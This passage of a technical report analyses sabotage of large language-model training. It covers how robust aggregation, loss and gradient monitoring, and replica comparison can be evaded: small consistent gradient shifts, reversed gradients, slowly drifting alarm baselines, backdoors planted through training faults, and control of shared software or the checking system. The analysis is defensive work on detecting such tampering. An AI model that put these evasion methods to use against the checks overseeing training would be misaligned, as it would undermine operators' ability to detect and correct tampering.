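The four workers in the earlier example sent gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. If a fifth worker sends −9, the average becomes (4 − 9) / 5 = −1.0, and the weight moves in the wrong direction. Clipping the average would make the step smaller but wouldn't change its direction.

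The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the workers' values for each entry of the gradient. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry, but it drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole gradients. To tolerate f bad workers out of n, it adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the gradient with the smallest total and discards the rest. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so Krum needs at least five workers to tolerate one bad one.

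The table shows what each rule returns when the fifth worker sends an extreme value and when it sends a plausible one.

| Rule | Fifth worker sends −9 | Fifth worker sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.0 | 0.96 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0, after a tie with 0.8 |

All three robust rules handle the −9. The 0.8 is harder because an honest worker sent the same number, so the five values alone don't show which of the two is false. In that case, the trimmed mean is further from 1.0 than the plain average.

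### Staying inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much harm plausible values can do. Earlier attacks had used extreme gradients, and the defences looked for those. In the paper's attack, all the corrupted workers shifted every entry slightly in the same way, by no more than honest workers ordinarily differ from one another. They could estimate this normal spread from their own data, without seeing the honest workers' data.

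The experiments used 51 workers and small image-recognition networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, the network had about a million weights and reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20% of the workers and shifted their values by one standard deviation. They also tested Bulyan, which uses Krum to choose a set of workers and then takes a trimmed mean. The losses they report must be relative to the original accuracy, since Krum's 66% loss is larger than 59.6%. The last column shows the remaining accuracy, calculated from these losses.

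| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Random guessing would give 10%. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift. With a fifth of the workers off by one standard deviation, the average moved by only 0.2 standard deviations. But an operator who goes back to plain averaging is vulnerable to the much cruder attack that uses a huge value.

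Krum fails because it favors gradients that are close to others, and corrupted gradients can be closer than honest ones. Suppose that each of the d entries of an honest gradient varies around the mean with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2dσ². A corrupted gradient that is zσ from the mean in every entry is at a squared distance of only about (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest one. If z is less than 1, the corrupted gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. At z = 1, the value in the experiment, the two distances are equal, but Krum still prefers the corrupted gradients because they are identical, so the distances between them are zero. In that experiment, Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of the workers corrupted.

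Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to an input the attacker chooses. They corrupted 24% of the workers to make the network give a fixed answer to any picture with a bright square in one corner. Under the three robust rules, the CIFAR-10 network gave that answer for 81% to 95% of such pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, a drop that an operator training a new model might not notice. With plain averaging and the same settings, the backdoor failed, although a stronger version succeeded on a simpler task.

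### Reversing the direction

Guarantees for robust rules usually bound the distance between the rule's result and the average of the honest gradients. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, noted that the result also has to point in the right direction. When a model is nearly trained, the true gradient is close to zero, so a result can be very close to it and still point the opposite way, which makes the loss rise.

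In their example for the median, three honest workers have gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which comes from an honest worker but has the wrong sign. In their example for Krum, six honest gradients lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum picks −0.1 because those three values are so close together. Earlier tests of Krum had used very large reversed gradients, which it rejects easily.

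Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a network of four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for patterns). They corrupted 12 workers to attack the median and 11 to attack Krum, close to the most that either rule is supposed to tolerate. Both rules failed, and training with the median made no progress even when the corrupted workers sent only zeros. The paper shows the losses only as curves.

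Under their theorem for the median, reversal becomes possible with 13 honest workers and 12 corrupted ones once every entry of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 of the standard deviation of the noise. Gradients shrink during training while the noise remains, so a run tends to become more vulnerable over time. An attacker would need nearly half the workers for this, far more than the fifth that Baruch and colleagues used.

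### Remembering what each worker sent

Median, trimmed mean and Krum use only the current step's gradients, so they can't detect a worker that keeps biasing its gradients in the same direction. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that for any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps, there are training problems on which the error never falls below roughly δσ²/μ, however long training continues. Here δ is the share of Byzantine workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

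Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed SafeguardSGD, a filter that keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients and removes any worker whose sum strays too far from the others. Over many steps, honest noise partly cancels while a constant shift accumulates. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations per step is hidden by the noise in a single step, but after 1,000 steps it adds up to 300 standard deviations, compared with about 32 for the noise.

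They tested the filter with ten workers, four of them corrupted, training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7% accuracy. Krum can't tolerate four corrupted workers out of ten even in theory, so the table gives its results with three.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum, three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
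| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% |
| Reversed gradients kept just within SafeguardSGD's limits | 89.3% | 21.4% | 28.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to an attacker who knows the defence. SafeguardSGD caught none of the corrupted workers, but those workers could do only modest damage without crossing its limits. The damage was greater on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, where the same attack left accuracy at 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under attacks not designed for the filter. To set the limits, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to run the task in advance on a worker they knew to be honest.

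Karimireddy and colleagues instead had each worker send a running average of its own gradients, called worker momentum. If this covers about the last ten steps, the variance of the honest workers' messages falls by a factor of ten or more, and a constant shift has less noise to hide in. They combined it with a rule called centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's result, v, and limits how far each worker can pull it:

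new v = v + (1/n) × the sum of (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / |mᵢ − v|)

Here mᵢ is worker i's message, |mᵢ − v| is its distance from v, and τ is the limit. In the five-worker example with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3, the −9 pulls by only −0.3, so the result is 1.0 − 0.3/5 = 0.94. One worker can move the result by at most τ/n per step.

With 25 workers on CIFAR-10, this combination nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers, even with 5 workers corrupted by Baruch's attack or 11 by Xie's. The proof covers only up to 10% bad workers, and its error bound includes a factor of 4,000, so the bound is of little use for predicting the error in a real run.

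Variance reduction shrinks the noise further. In one form, each worker computes gradients for the same data at both the old and the new weights and uses the difference to correct its running average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this speeds up convergence, though it requires roughly twice as much gradient computation. Malinovskii proved in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, that clipping such differences also works when only some of the workers take part in each round. He lists "realistic Byzantine robustness" as a problem for future work.

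All these defences depend on tracking each worker from step to step. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of workers can be Byzantine at each step, their impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly get around this by clearing the record every few passes through the data, which let their filter cope when good and bad workers swapped places that often. An attacker who can move between machines faster than that has the same advantage against these records as against tests that wait for an error to recur.

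### What theory can promise

Even the best possible rule makes an error that depends on how much honest workers disagree. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of robustness that compares the rule's error with the spread of the honest gradients in the direction where they vary most. With f bad workers out of n, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than √(f / (n − 2f)) times that spread. This is about 9% of the spread for one bad worker among 128, and 71% for one among four. If half or more of the workers are bad, no guarantee is possible.

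Bigger batches or averaging over time can reduce ordinary noise. But if honest workers hold different kinds of data, their gradients differ even without noise. Averaging can't remove this difference, so an attacker can always hide within it. Hospitals or phone owners training a shared model have this problem, but a company that owns all its training data can shuffle it so that every worker sees a similar mixture.

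Even with shuffling, robust rules can discard rare but correct information. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network with no attacker, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With the median, the network learned only the two most common digits and its accuracy stuck at 75%. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not fail in this way. They warn that language data may cause similar trouble. Many language models keep a separate list of numbers for each input word, and that list receives a gradient only when the word appears in the batch. If fewer than half the workers see a rare word in a given step, the median of its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing about it at the input.

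Boudou and colleagues asked whether a Byzantine worker, which can send anything, does more harm than one that computes honestly on poisoned data. They measured how much the trained model's loss on an example can change when one honest training example is replaced, which indicates how well the model will handle new data. When f of the n workers are bad and f is at least n/3, poisoned data adds an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to this change, while Byzantine workers can add an amount proportional to its square root, which is larger. The result applies to bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have, and the lower bound for Byzantine workers isn't proven when fewer than a third are bad. It still suggests that controlling machines' arithmetic helps an attacker more than controlling their data.

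### Giving several workers the same data

An operator who controls the data can also use gradient coding, which means giving the same piece of the batch to several workers, comparing their gradients and taking a majority vote before averaging. Honest workers send identical results, so an attacker cannot pass off a false gradient as normal variation between workers. Karimireddy and colleagues note that such methods suit a data centre, where the operator has full control over the workers, but not federated learning.

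The most cautious version uses 2f + 1 copies of every piece to tolerate f bad workers, so the bad ones can never outvote the rest. Draco, a 2018 scheme by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, works on this principle. ByzShield, by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, uses fewer copies and spreads them across workers so that any group of bad workers wins few votes.

Suppose nine workers compute nine pieces of a batch, with three copies of each piece. If the workers form three fixed groups, and everyone in a group computes the same three pieces, two bad workers in one group win the vote on three of the nine pieces. With the same total work, the operator can instead arrange the pieces in a 3 × 3 grid. Three workers take one row each, three take one column each, and the other three split the grid into sets that each have one piece from every row and column. Any two workers then share at most one piece, so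 two bad workers can corrupt only one of the nine.

Voting, like comparing two replicas on the same batch, needs bitwise determinism and fails if all the copies run the same altered software.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test robust rules on language models, but at a small scale. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) trains a model with about 400,000 weights on Shakespeare, using 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights, but the task is sorting text into topics, and the whole experiment runs on a single-GPU workstation.

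The most informative recent result comes from *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026), which addresses a different problem. It aims to let people who contribute data to a shared model prove later that the model was trained on it. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the text, and the assumed attacker is a server that uses robust aggregation to filter it out.

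They report that most rules with the best theoretical guarantees can't achieve them on large language models, because finding the direction in which the gradients vary most takes too much computation. RandEigen, which they consider the best practical method, instead looks for outliers in random low-dimensional summaries of the updates. It removed most of the existing watermarks they tried. They then designed updates that deviated from normal ones slightly but consistently, and the watermark survived. In a fine-tuned Qwen model, the signal from a watermark in 13.3% of the data would occur by chance about once in 20 billion tries. With the watermark in 3.3% of the data, the signal would occur by chance about once in 55 tries.

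Huang and colleagues added a harmless watermark and did not try to damage the model. But their method exploits the same weakness as the 2019 attack by Baruch and colleagues, which is that a rule that filters each round's updates can still let a small, steady influence build up. Their method worked on language models against a much newer defence.

### Whether this fits a frontier run

A frontier run has some advantages over the federated setting because the operator shuffles the data, knows every machine's identity and can give two workers the same batch. But the layout of the computation causes more trouble.

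In the earlier made-up layout of 2,048 GPUs, each group of 16 GPUs processes one of 128 shares of the batch and counts as one worker. A wrong number from any GPU can affect the rest of its group's calculation, so an attacker who controls 13 GPUs in different groups, or 0.6% of the total, controls more than 10% of the workers. That is beyond the proven limit for centred clipping. With 64 GPUs in different groups, about 3% of the total, the attacker controls half the workers, and no rule can guarantee anything. A run with only four workers could not use Krum.

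Most of the theory also assumes a trustworthy server that sees every gradient. Large runs have no such server. They combine gradients with all-reduce, which passes along only running totals, and a median can't be calculated from those. Sending every gradient to one place would be impractical, since 128 gradients for a model with 400 billion weights total about 100 terabytes at two bytes per number.

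Each worker could instead collect all 128 values for its own 1/128 of the entries, take the median for each entry and send the results to the others. The total traffic would be about the same as for all-reduce, but every worker would have to exchange data with every other worker, which puts more strain on the network. A corrupted worker could also send any values for its entries, and every copy of the model would receive the same wrong values. To prevent that, several machines would have to calculate each median and compare their answers.

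Memory is another obstacle for defences that use past gradients. Ordinary training keeps running averages of the combined gradients, so the GPUs can divide them up. Worker momentum needs a separate full-size average for every worker. For 400 billion weights at four bytes each, that is 1.6 terabytes per worker, or 100 gigabytes on each of its 16 GPUs, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Centred clipping alone needs much less memory, but something other than the sender must do the clipping, because a corrupted worker could skip it.

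Robust rules also waste some of the honest workers' computation. If the noise follows a bell curve, the median of many workers' gradients is about as noisy as the average of 64% as many. With 128 workers, basic Krum keeps one gradient and discards the other 127, though Blanchard and colleagues describe a way to repeat it that uses more of them.

There seems to be no public evidence that any frontier developer uses these rules in production. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system whose top priority is detecting and recovering from failures, and the published accounts from Google, Meta and Poolside also focus on finding faulty machines. This makes sense for accidental faults, because engineers can remove a bad machine and keep using the efficient average.

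With plain averaging, one corrupted worker among 128 that stays within one standard deviation of the honest mean moves the average by less than 1% of a standard deviation. None of these experiments tested a shift that small, and its effect on a large model is unknown. The shift would have to continue for a long time to matter, and by then a record of each worker's gradients would expose it.

Such a record can be small. Each worker could report a short random projection of its gradient, which is a few numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all the entries. The operator would add up each worker's projections over thousands of steps and look for a worker whose totals show a consistent bias in one direction. A worker could not easily lie about its projection, because the workers' projections must add up to the projection of the total gradient, like the sums that check an all-reduce. The operator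 would have to keep the random weights secret until the workers had sent their gradients, as in Freivalds' check. This method would not change the average or the all-reduce, but it remains untested on a large run.

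## Whether loss and gradient monitoring reveals slow, deliberate degradation

Operators also monitor loss and gradients to see how well the model is learning. This takes almost no extra computing and can reveal harm from any source, including tampering with data or with software that every machine shares, which checksums and replays can miss. But a slow decline can look like ordinary training.

### What operators watch

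The main signal is the training loss, which the run already computes at every step. It falls steeply at first and then slowly, and it fluctuates from step to step because some batches of text are harder to predict than others. Operators also track the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, because a spike can push the weights far in a bad direction. If the loss becomes infinite or "not a number", the training software typically skips that update.

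Training loss can fall without the model getting better at useful tasks, so during a large run, operators benchmark recent checkpoints on separate machines.

Loss and gradient measurements mean little without expected values to compare them with. Developers usually train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extrapolate it to the large model. The prediction has to be very accurate to reveal sabotage. Suppose each doubling of computation lowers the loss by 3%. A model whose loss is 1% above the prediction then performs like one trained with about 20% less computation, so developers whose prediction has a 1% margin of error could miss sabotage that wasted a fifth of the run.

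Developers can also compare the run with an earlier one. In *OpGuard*, a paper on debugging large training runs, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn that loss and gradient norms are noisy signals in such comparisons and that an error is easily diluted across millions of operations.

### What hardware faults do to these signals

Only 3 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found at ByteDance caused visible training failures, so an operator who waited for a failure would have missed the other 15.

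*LLM-PRISM* examines in detail how the loss responds to a faulty chip. Researchers from NVIDIA and two universities simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 GPU and recorded the resulting patterns of wrong numbers. They then reproduced these patterns on one of the 16 GPUs used in each of 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 language models with 124 million or 355 million weights.

They judged the finished models by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. They counted any run within 1% of the normal result as unchanged, because fault-free runs differed by up to 1%. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats.

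| Format | Unchanged | Finished with a different perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, an older 16-bit format | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| bfloat16, the usual format for large runs | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

An operator would notice a crash. The runs in the middle column are harder to notice, because some had no spikes or invalid numbers and their loss settled above its normal level. The researchers could see this because they had fault-free runs to compare. In other runs, the loss was indistinguishable from normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model.

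Faults in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but faults in 5% or more of steps caused harm. Faults that began earlier in training did more damage.

Ma and colleagues saw the same drift on their 15 faulty machines. One machine made its first error only after 450 steps, but its weights then drifted about as fast as those on machines that made errors much more often. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and the shape of the loss surface determines how quickly the paths separate. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of harm.

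They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer multiple-choice questions. On some faulty machines, the loss spiked partway through and recovered. On one machine, the spike came near the end, and the resulting model got every question in one test wrong, while the model trained on healthy hardware scored 91%.

Later experiments at Amazon, on 12 faulty machines, linked the damage to how stable the training was. With a moderate learning rate, the worst machine's final loss was only 0.17% above a healthy machine's. With a learning rate ten times higher, five machines ended with losses more than 0.5% worse, and training diverged on one. When the researchers used the higher learning rate but started from a healthy checkpoint saved after 2,000 steps, the worst machine's loss was 0.05% above a healthy machine's.

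The higher learning rate also gave the better result on healthy hardware, so operators have a reason to train close to the unstable range. The early steps need the closest monitoring, but the loss also changes fastest then, and a normal curve is hardest to define.

The gradient norm reveals some errors that don't show up in the loss. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplications in a 60-million-weight model. Some errors in the backward pass raised the norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, but errors in the forward pass caused no such spikes. Healthy training also produces spikes, so a spike alone doesn't prove corruption.

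### Small errors that do lasting damage

An error's immediate effect on the loss is a poor guide to the lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*'s tests, errors in most parts of the forward pass made the loss jump, but later, correct steps repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys did lasting damage that was harder to see. Attention converts its inputs into weights that add up to 1, which hides even large errors from later checks, although the model has still used the wrong words and learned from them.

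In a separate test, the researchers injected errors 813 times over about 800 training steps into a Llama model with about a billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 600 million. They tested several kinds of alarm that would trigger a recomputation on detecting an error. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a fault-free run.

| Alarm | Llama, 10 wrong numbers each time | Llama, 100,000 wrong numbers | Qwen3, 10 wrong numbers | Qwen3, 100,000 wrong numbers |
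|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Diverged | 0.023 | Diverged |
| Invalid numbers | 0.017 | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.127 |
| Spike in the loss | 0.017 | 0.115 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| Unusual change in the size of the update | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The alarms for invalid numbers and loss spikes prevented divergence when errors were large but did almost nothing about small ones. With the alarm that Altenbernd and colleagues proposed (last row), small errors did two to four times as much lasting damage as large ones, presumably because large ones were more likely to trigger a recomputation. An attacker who knew about such an alarm would have good reason to keep the errors small.

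TrainSDC's own protections kept the extra loss below 0.001 in all four cases, although all of these errors were random.

### The arithmetic of a slow shift

Even if no single step looks unusual, an operator can add up small deviations over many steps. A simple model shows how well this works. Suppose sabotage shifts a monitored quantity, such as the loss, by b at every step, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of σ. After n steps the shifts add up to nb. The noise partly cancels and adds up to only about σ√n. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

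nb / (σ√n) = b√n / σ

A worker that adds a constant bias to its gradients becomes easier to detect the longer the attack lasts, which is why SafeguardSGD's running sums can expose it.

But an attacker who wants to do a fixed amount of harm can spread it over more steps. If the total harm is H = nb, each step needs a shift of only H/n, and the signal becomes

H / (σ√n)

The table uses H = 100 and σ = 1. It assumes the operator raises an alarm when the signal plus noise exceeds 3, which would happen by chance about once in 740 tests of a clean run.

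| Steps | Shift per step | Accumulated noise | Signal | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 32 | 3.2 | About 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | About 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | About 0.2% |

The same harm is obvious over 100 steps and nearly invisible over 10,000.

Under this model, an attacker who keeps the signal at 3 or below can do at most 3σ√n of total harm. With σ = 1, that is 300 over 10,000 steps and 3,000 over a million, so a run a hundred times longer allows only ten times as much hidden harm. If each honest step makes one unit of progress, the attacker can undo at most 3% of the progress in the shorter run and 0.3% in the longer one.

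This depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the operator knows exactly what a fault-free run would look like. If the expected value is wrong by δ per step, that error adds up as fast as the sabotage does, so the signal can never rise above b/δ, however long the operator watches. With b = 0.01 and σ = 1, a million steps would give a signal of 10 if the baseline were perfect, but just under 1 if δ were also 0.01.

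The baseline for loss and gradients is uncertain because an operator normally does a large run only once. Repeating the whole run would give a much better baseline but would double the computing. Other replicas in the same run can't provide a baseline because they share the same weights, including any damage.

The model also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If several hard batches come in a row, their noise cancels more slowly, and the operator needs more steps to see the same shift. Finally, it assumes that harm simply adds up, which may not be true in training.

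### Alarms that learn what is normal

When no reliable baseline exists, many alarms compute one from the run itself. A fixed threshold would eventually become too strict or too loose because the normal size of the gradient changes during training. But an attacker who can influence the run's recent behaviour can also shift that baseline.

Suppose an alarm goes off when the gradient norm is more than 10% above its average over the last 100 steps. A sudden rise from 1.0 to 1.5 triggers it. If the norm instead grows from 1.0 by 0.05% per step, the average lags about 50 steps behind, so the norm is never more than about 2.5% above the average. After 1,000 steps the norm has reached 1.65 without an alarm.

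Security researchers have studied gradual attacks on detectors that learn the normal pattern of network traffic and flag departures from it. They call these "boiling frog" attacks, after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. There seems to be no published test of such an attack on the monitors of a large training run.

TrainSDC compares how much each GPU's layers change the size of the numbers passing through them, using a threshold learned from the last 64 accepted steps. To stop a faulty GPU from changing the threshold, it leaves the most unusual GPU out of each step's record and doesn't record steps that it rejects. These precautions suit a single accidental fault, but if several GPUs drifted together, some of their values would still enter the record and could gradually raise the threshold. The threshold has a minimum, taken from fault-free steps, but no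 maximum.

Altenbernd and colleagues take their baseline from the warm-up, the first 1,000 steps, when the learning rate gradually rises. Corruption during the warm-up could shift this baseline, though later behaviour can't. Their alarm also compares each update with the previous one, so a change spread over thousands of steps would be too small at each step to trigger it.

An operator could reduce the problem by capping the threshold and raising a separate alarm when it moves too far. Comparing the run with its behaviour thousands of steps earlier would also help. These methods would still have to allow for normal change, and an attacker could try to stay within that allowance.

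### Whether invisible harm matters

The best reason not to worry is that training tolerates many small errors, so harm that is too small to see may also be too small to matter. Experiments on faulty hardware support this argument. At least 57% of the runs in LLM-PRISM ended with a normal perplexity even though one GPU had a permanent defect. Ma and colleagues ran every calculation on a faulty machine, whereas averaging over many replicas in a large cluster would dilute the errors.

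Ma and colleagues also compared the effects of hardware faults with those of shuffling the training data differently. On one test, changing the shuffle altered 6.7% of the model's answers, while faulty machines altered at most 6.2%, excluding the model that the late spike ruined. Operators accept differences of this size as normal random variation.

The results of Altenbernd and colleagues allow an estimate of the possible damage. Their 60-million-weight model had a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps, which varied by about 0.006, or 0.14%, between random seeds. If each doubling of computing lowers the loss by 3%, a loss 0.14% higher is equivalent to losing about 3% of the run's computing. Sabotage within that range would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't delay a rival by months.

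It is less clear whether training fully absorbs small errors. Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often they injected faults during those 1,000 steps. The last column shows the increase in loss divided by the approximate number of faulty steps.

| Faulty steps | Final loss | Increase | Increase per faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 | 3.08 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
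| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | None measured | Unknown |

The experiment can't show whether training absorbed the harm from the single fault in the last row or whether the harm was too small to measure. If that fault did as much damage as each fault in the other rows, it would raise the loss by only 0.003 to 0.005, which is less than the variation between seeds. This uncertainty matters little for accidental faults at these rates, but it matters more for an attacker who can keep causing faults for hundreds of thousands of steps.

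Random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can push every error in the same direction. Results on random faults therefore can't show whether training would tolerate errors of the same size that all point one way.

### Harm that the loss doesn't measure

The argument that invisible harm is too small to matter also assumes that the loss measures everything the operator cares about. The loss is an average over all the text, so a serious weakness in one ability may hardly change it. LLM-PRISM includes a small example, in which some of its 355-million-weight models were also tested on filling in missing words in children's books and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose perplexity had stayed near normal still scored lower than fault-free models on both tests.

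Someone who chose the errors deliberately could make this gap larger. In an early demonstration, *FooBaR* (2021), Breier, Hou and colleagues simulated faults while training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. All 100 tampered networks of the main type scored between 96.9% and 98% on ordinary images, compared with about 97.3% for clean ones. But the faults let the researchers construct images that the tampered networks confidently misread as a digit chosen in advance. When the faults affected at least 25 neurons, this worked for 60% to 100% of the images.

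These networks had three hidden layers with at most 128 neurons each, and the attacker could see the training images and choose when the faults occurred. The result is mainly of historical interest, as an early case of training faults that left test scores unchanged. It doesn't show how hard the same attack would be on a language model with hundreds of billions of weights.

Tampered software can leave hidden weaknesses too. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on to machine-learning software that needed only one tampered training image to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three image-recognition datasets, and the resulting models passed the inspection tools the researchers tried.

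Held-out tests can reveal hidden harm only if they cover what the attacker targeted. An operator can improve the odds by testing many abilities separately, keeping some tests secret and checking for gaps between a model's loss and its scores. But more tests produce more false alarms. If an operator runs 1,000 tests and investigates every result that would occur by chance only once in 740 tests, a healthy model will trigger one or two investigations on average each time the tests are run.

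### What would settle the question

Researchers could answer much of this with controlled training runs. Each tampered run would have a clean counterpart with the same starting weights, data order and deterministic software, so any difference between the two would come from the injected errors. Some tampered runs would receive random errors, and others errors of the same size that always pushed in the same direction. If both types of error did similar damage, the evidence from faulty hardware would apply to saboteurs too.

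Comparing one clean run with one corrupted run would not be enough, because any error sends training onto a slightly different path, which may happen to end at a better or worse model. If the runs were unrelated, it would take about 72 clean and 72 corrupted runs for harm half the size of the standard deviation between runs to produce a difference of three standard errors. Starting each pair from a shared checkpoint should reduce that number, because clean runs from the same checkpoint can end very close together. In one of TrainSDC's small models, repeated clean runs finished within 0.0005 of each other in loss.

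The experiment would also need a separate team to try to identify the corrupted runs using only what a real operator sees, without the clean counterparts. Comparing the team's success with the measured harm would show how much damage an attacker could do before detection became likely. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether that amount grows or shrinks with scale, which is hard to tell from current studies because most use models with a few billion weights or fewer.

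## When the attacker controls what all the copies share

Nearly every check in a training cluster compares two results that should agree. In common-mode corruption, every copy has the same wrong result, so comparing them shows no difference.

Suppose a chip gets a certain calculation wrong once in 10,000 tries. If three chips fail independently, all three will be wrong together once in a trillion tries, and even then their wrong answers will rarely match. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that something all three share, such as a program, is wrong. The chance that all three give the same wrong answer is then about one in a million, and adding a hundred more chips won't lower it. Engineers can hope that accidental faults in shared parts are rare, but an attacker will look for those parts deliberately.

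Common-mode errors also happen by accident. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced odd results in his work to Intel's new Pentium processor. All the early Pentiums had the same mistake in a table they used for division, so each gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Comparing their answers with one another would not have revealed the error. Nicely could tell the chip was at fault because a computer with an older Intel processor, the 486, gave the right answer.

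### From one chip to the checks themselves

How much a check is worth against someone who knows about it depends on how much of the cluster that person can reach.

The most limited attacker controls a single chip. The other chips are uncompromised, so running the same computation on any of them can expose the bad one. Checks that the chip performs on itself are the most likely to fail, because a hardware Trojan may repeat its error.

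Rowhammer is one way to corrupt a GPU's memory on purpose. Repeatedly reading certain rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested this on three NVIDIA GPUs and flipped eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card, but none on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre chip. All eight were single flips, which error-correcting memory repairs, so turning on error correction looked like an adequate defence. *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) then produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, on four workstation GPU models. Some were double and triple flips that error correction could not repair, so the attack also worked on GPUs that had it turned on.

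These attacks start from a program that the attacker is already running on the GPU, but a frontier run normally has its GPUs to itself. The cards that Lin and Qu attacked also use GDDR memory, while the chips in the largest runs use stacked memory called HBM. The A100 uses HBM and withstood one attack, but one result on one chip is weak evidence that HBM is safe. An operator can keep error correction on, which still stops single flips, and keep other people's programs off the GPUs. The flipped bits may matter less to a training run than what Lin and Qu could do with them, which included gaining privileges that the attacker's program should not have. Those privileges could let an attacker who controls one program take control of the host.

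A host is a server with its operating system and, typically, eight GPUs. An attacker who controls it can falsify its reports as well as its results. Checks by other machines still work if they examine what the host actually sent. If a host reports the correct hash of its gradient and then puts a different gradient into the all-reduce, comparing hashes will find nothing, but the totals before and after the all-reduce won't match.

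The attacker may instead compromise the software image or the compiler. The image contains the operating system, libraries and training code that every host loads, and the compiler translates source code into instructions for the chips. Either one affects all the hosts at once, so the replicas agree and robust aggregation has no honest majority to rely on. Bitwise determinism helps the attacker, since every replay reproduces the same wrong number. A checksum can still expose a wrong product if the code that computes it doesn't come from the compromised image or compiler.

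Finally, the attacker may control the checking system, meaning the test programs, the software that compares hashes and the storage for the results. This control alone doesn't change the model, but it makes every other attack easier. One tampered GPU could then corrupt a run for months without anyone seeing an alarm. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used this kind of control to show operators normal readings while it changed how the centrifuges ran.

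The table shows which checks still work at each level. In the last column, the attacker controls the checking system and at least one machine.

| Check | One chip | One host | Software that every host loads | Checking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tests | Only if the fault appears during a test | No, the host can report a pass | No, the chips are healthy | No |
| Comparing replicas' weights | Yes, for errors after the average | Only if another machine reads the weights | No | No |
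| Checksums on the arithmetic | Yes, unless the errors cancel or are very small | Only if another machine does the checking | Only if the checking code comes from elsewhere | No |
| Repeating the work on another machine | Yes | Yes, if the host can't change the record of its first result | Only with separately built software | Only if the results go to someone else |
| Robust aggregation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | Limits the damage, if it runs elsewhere |
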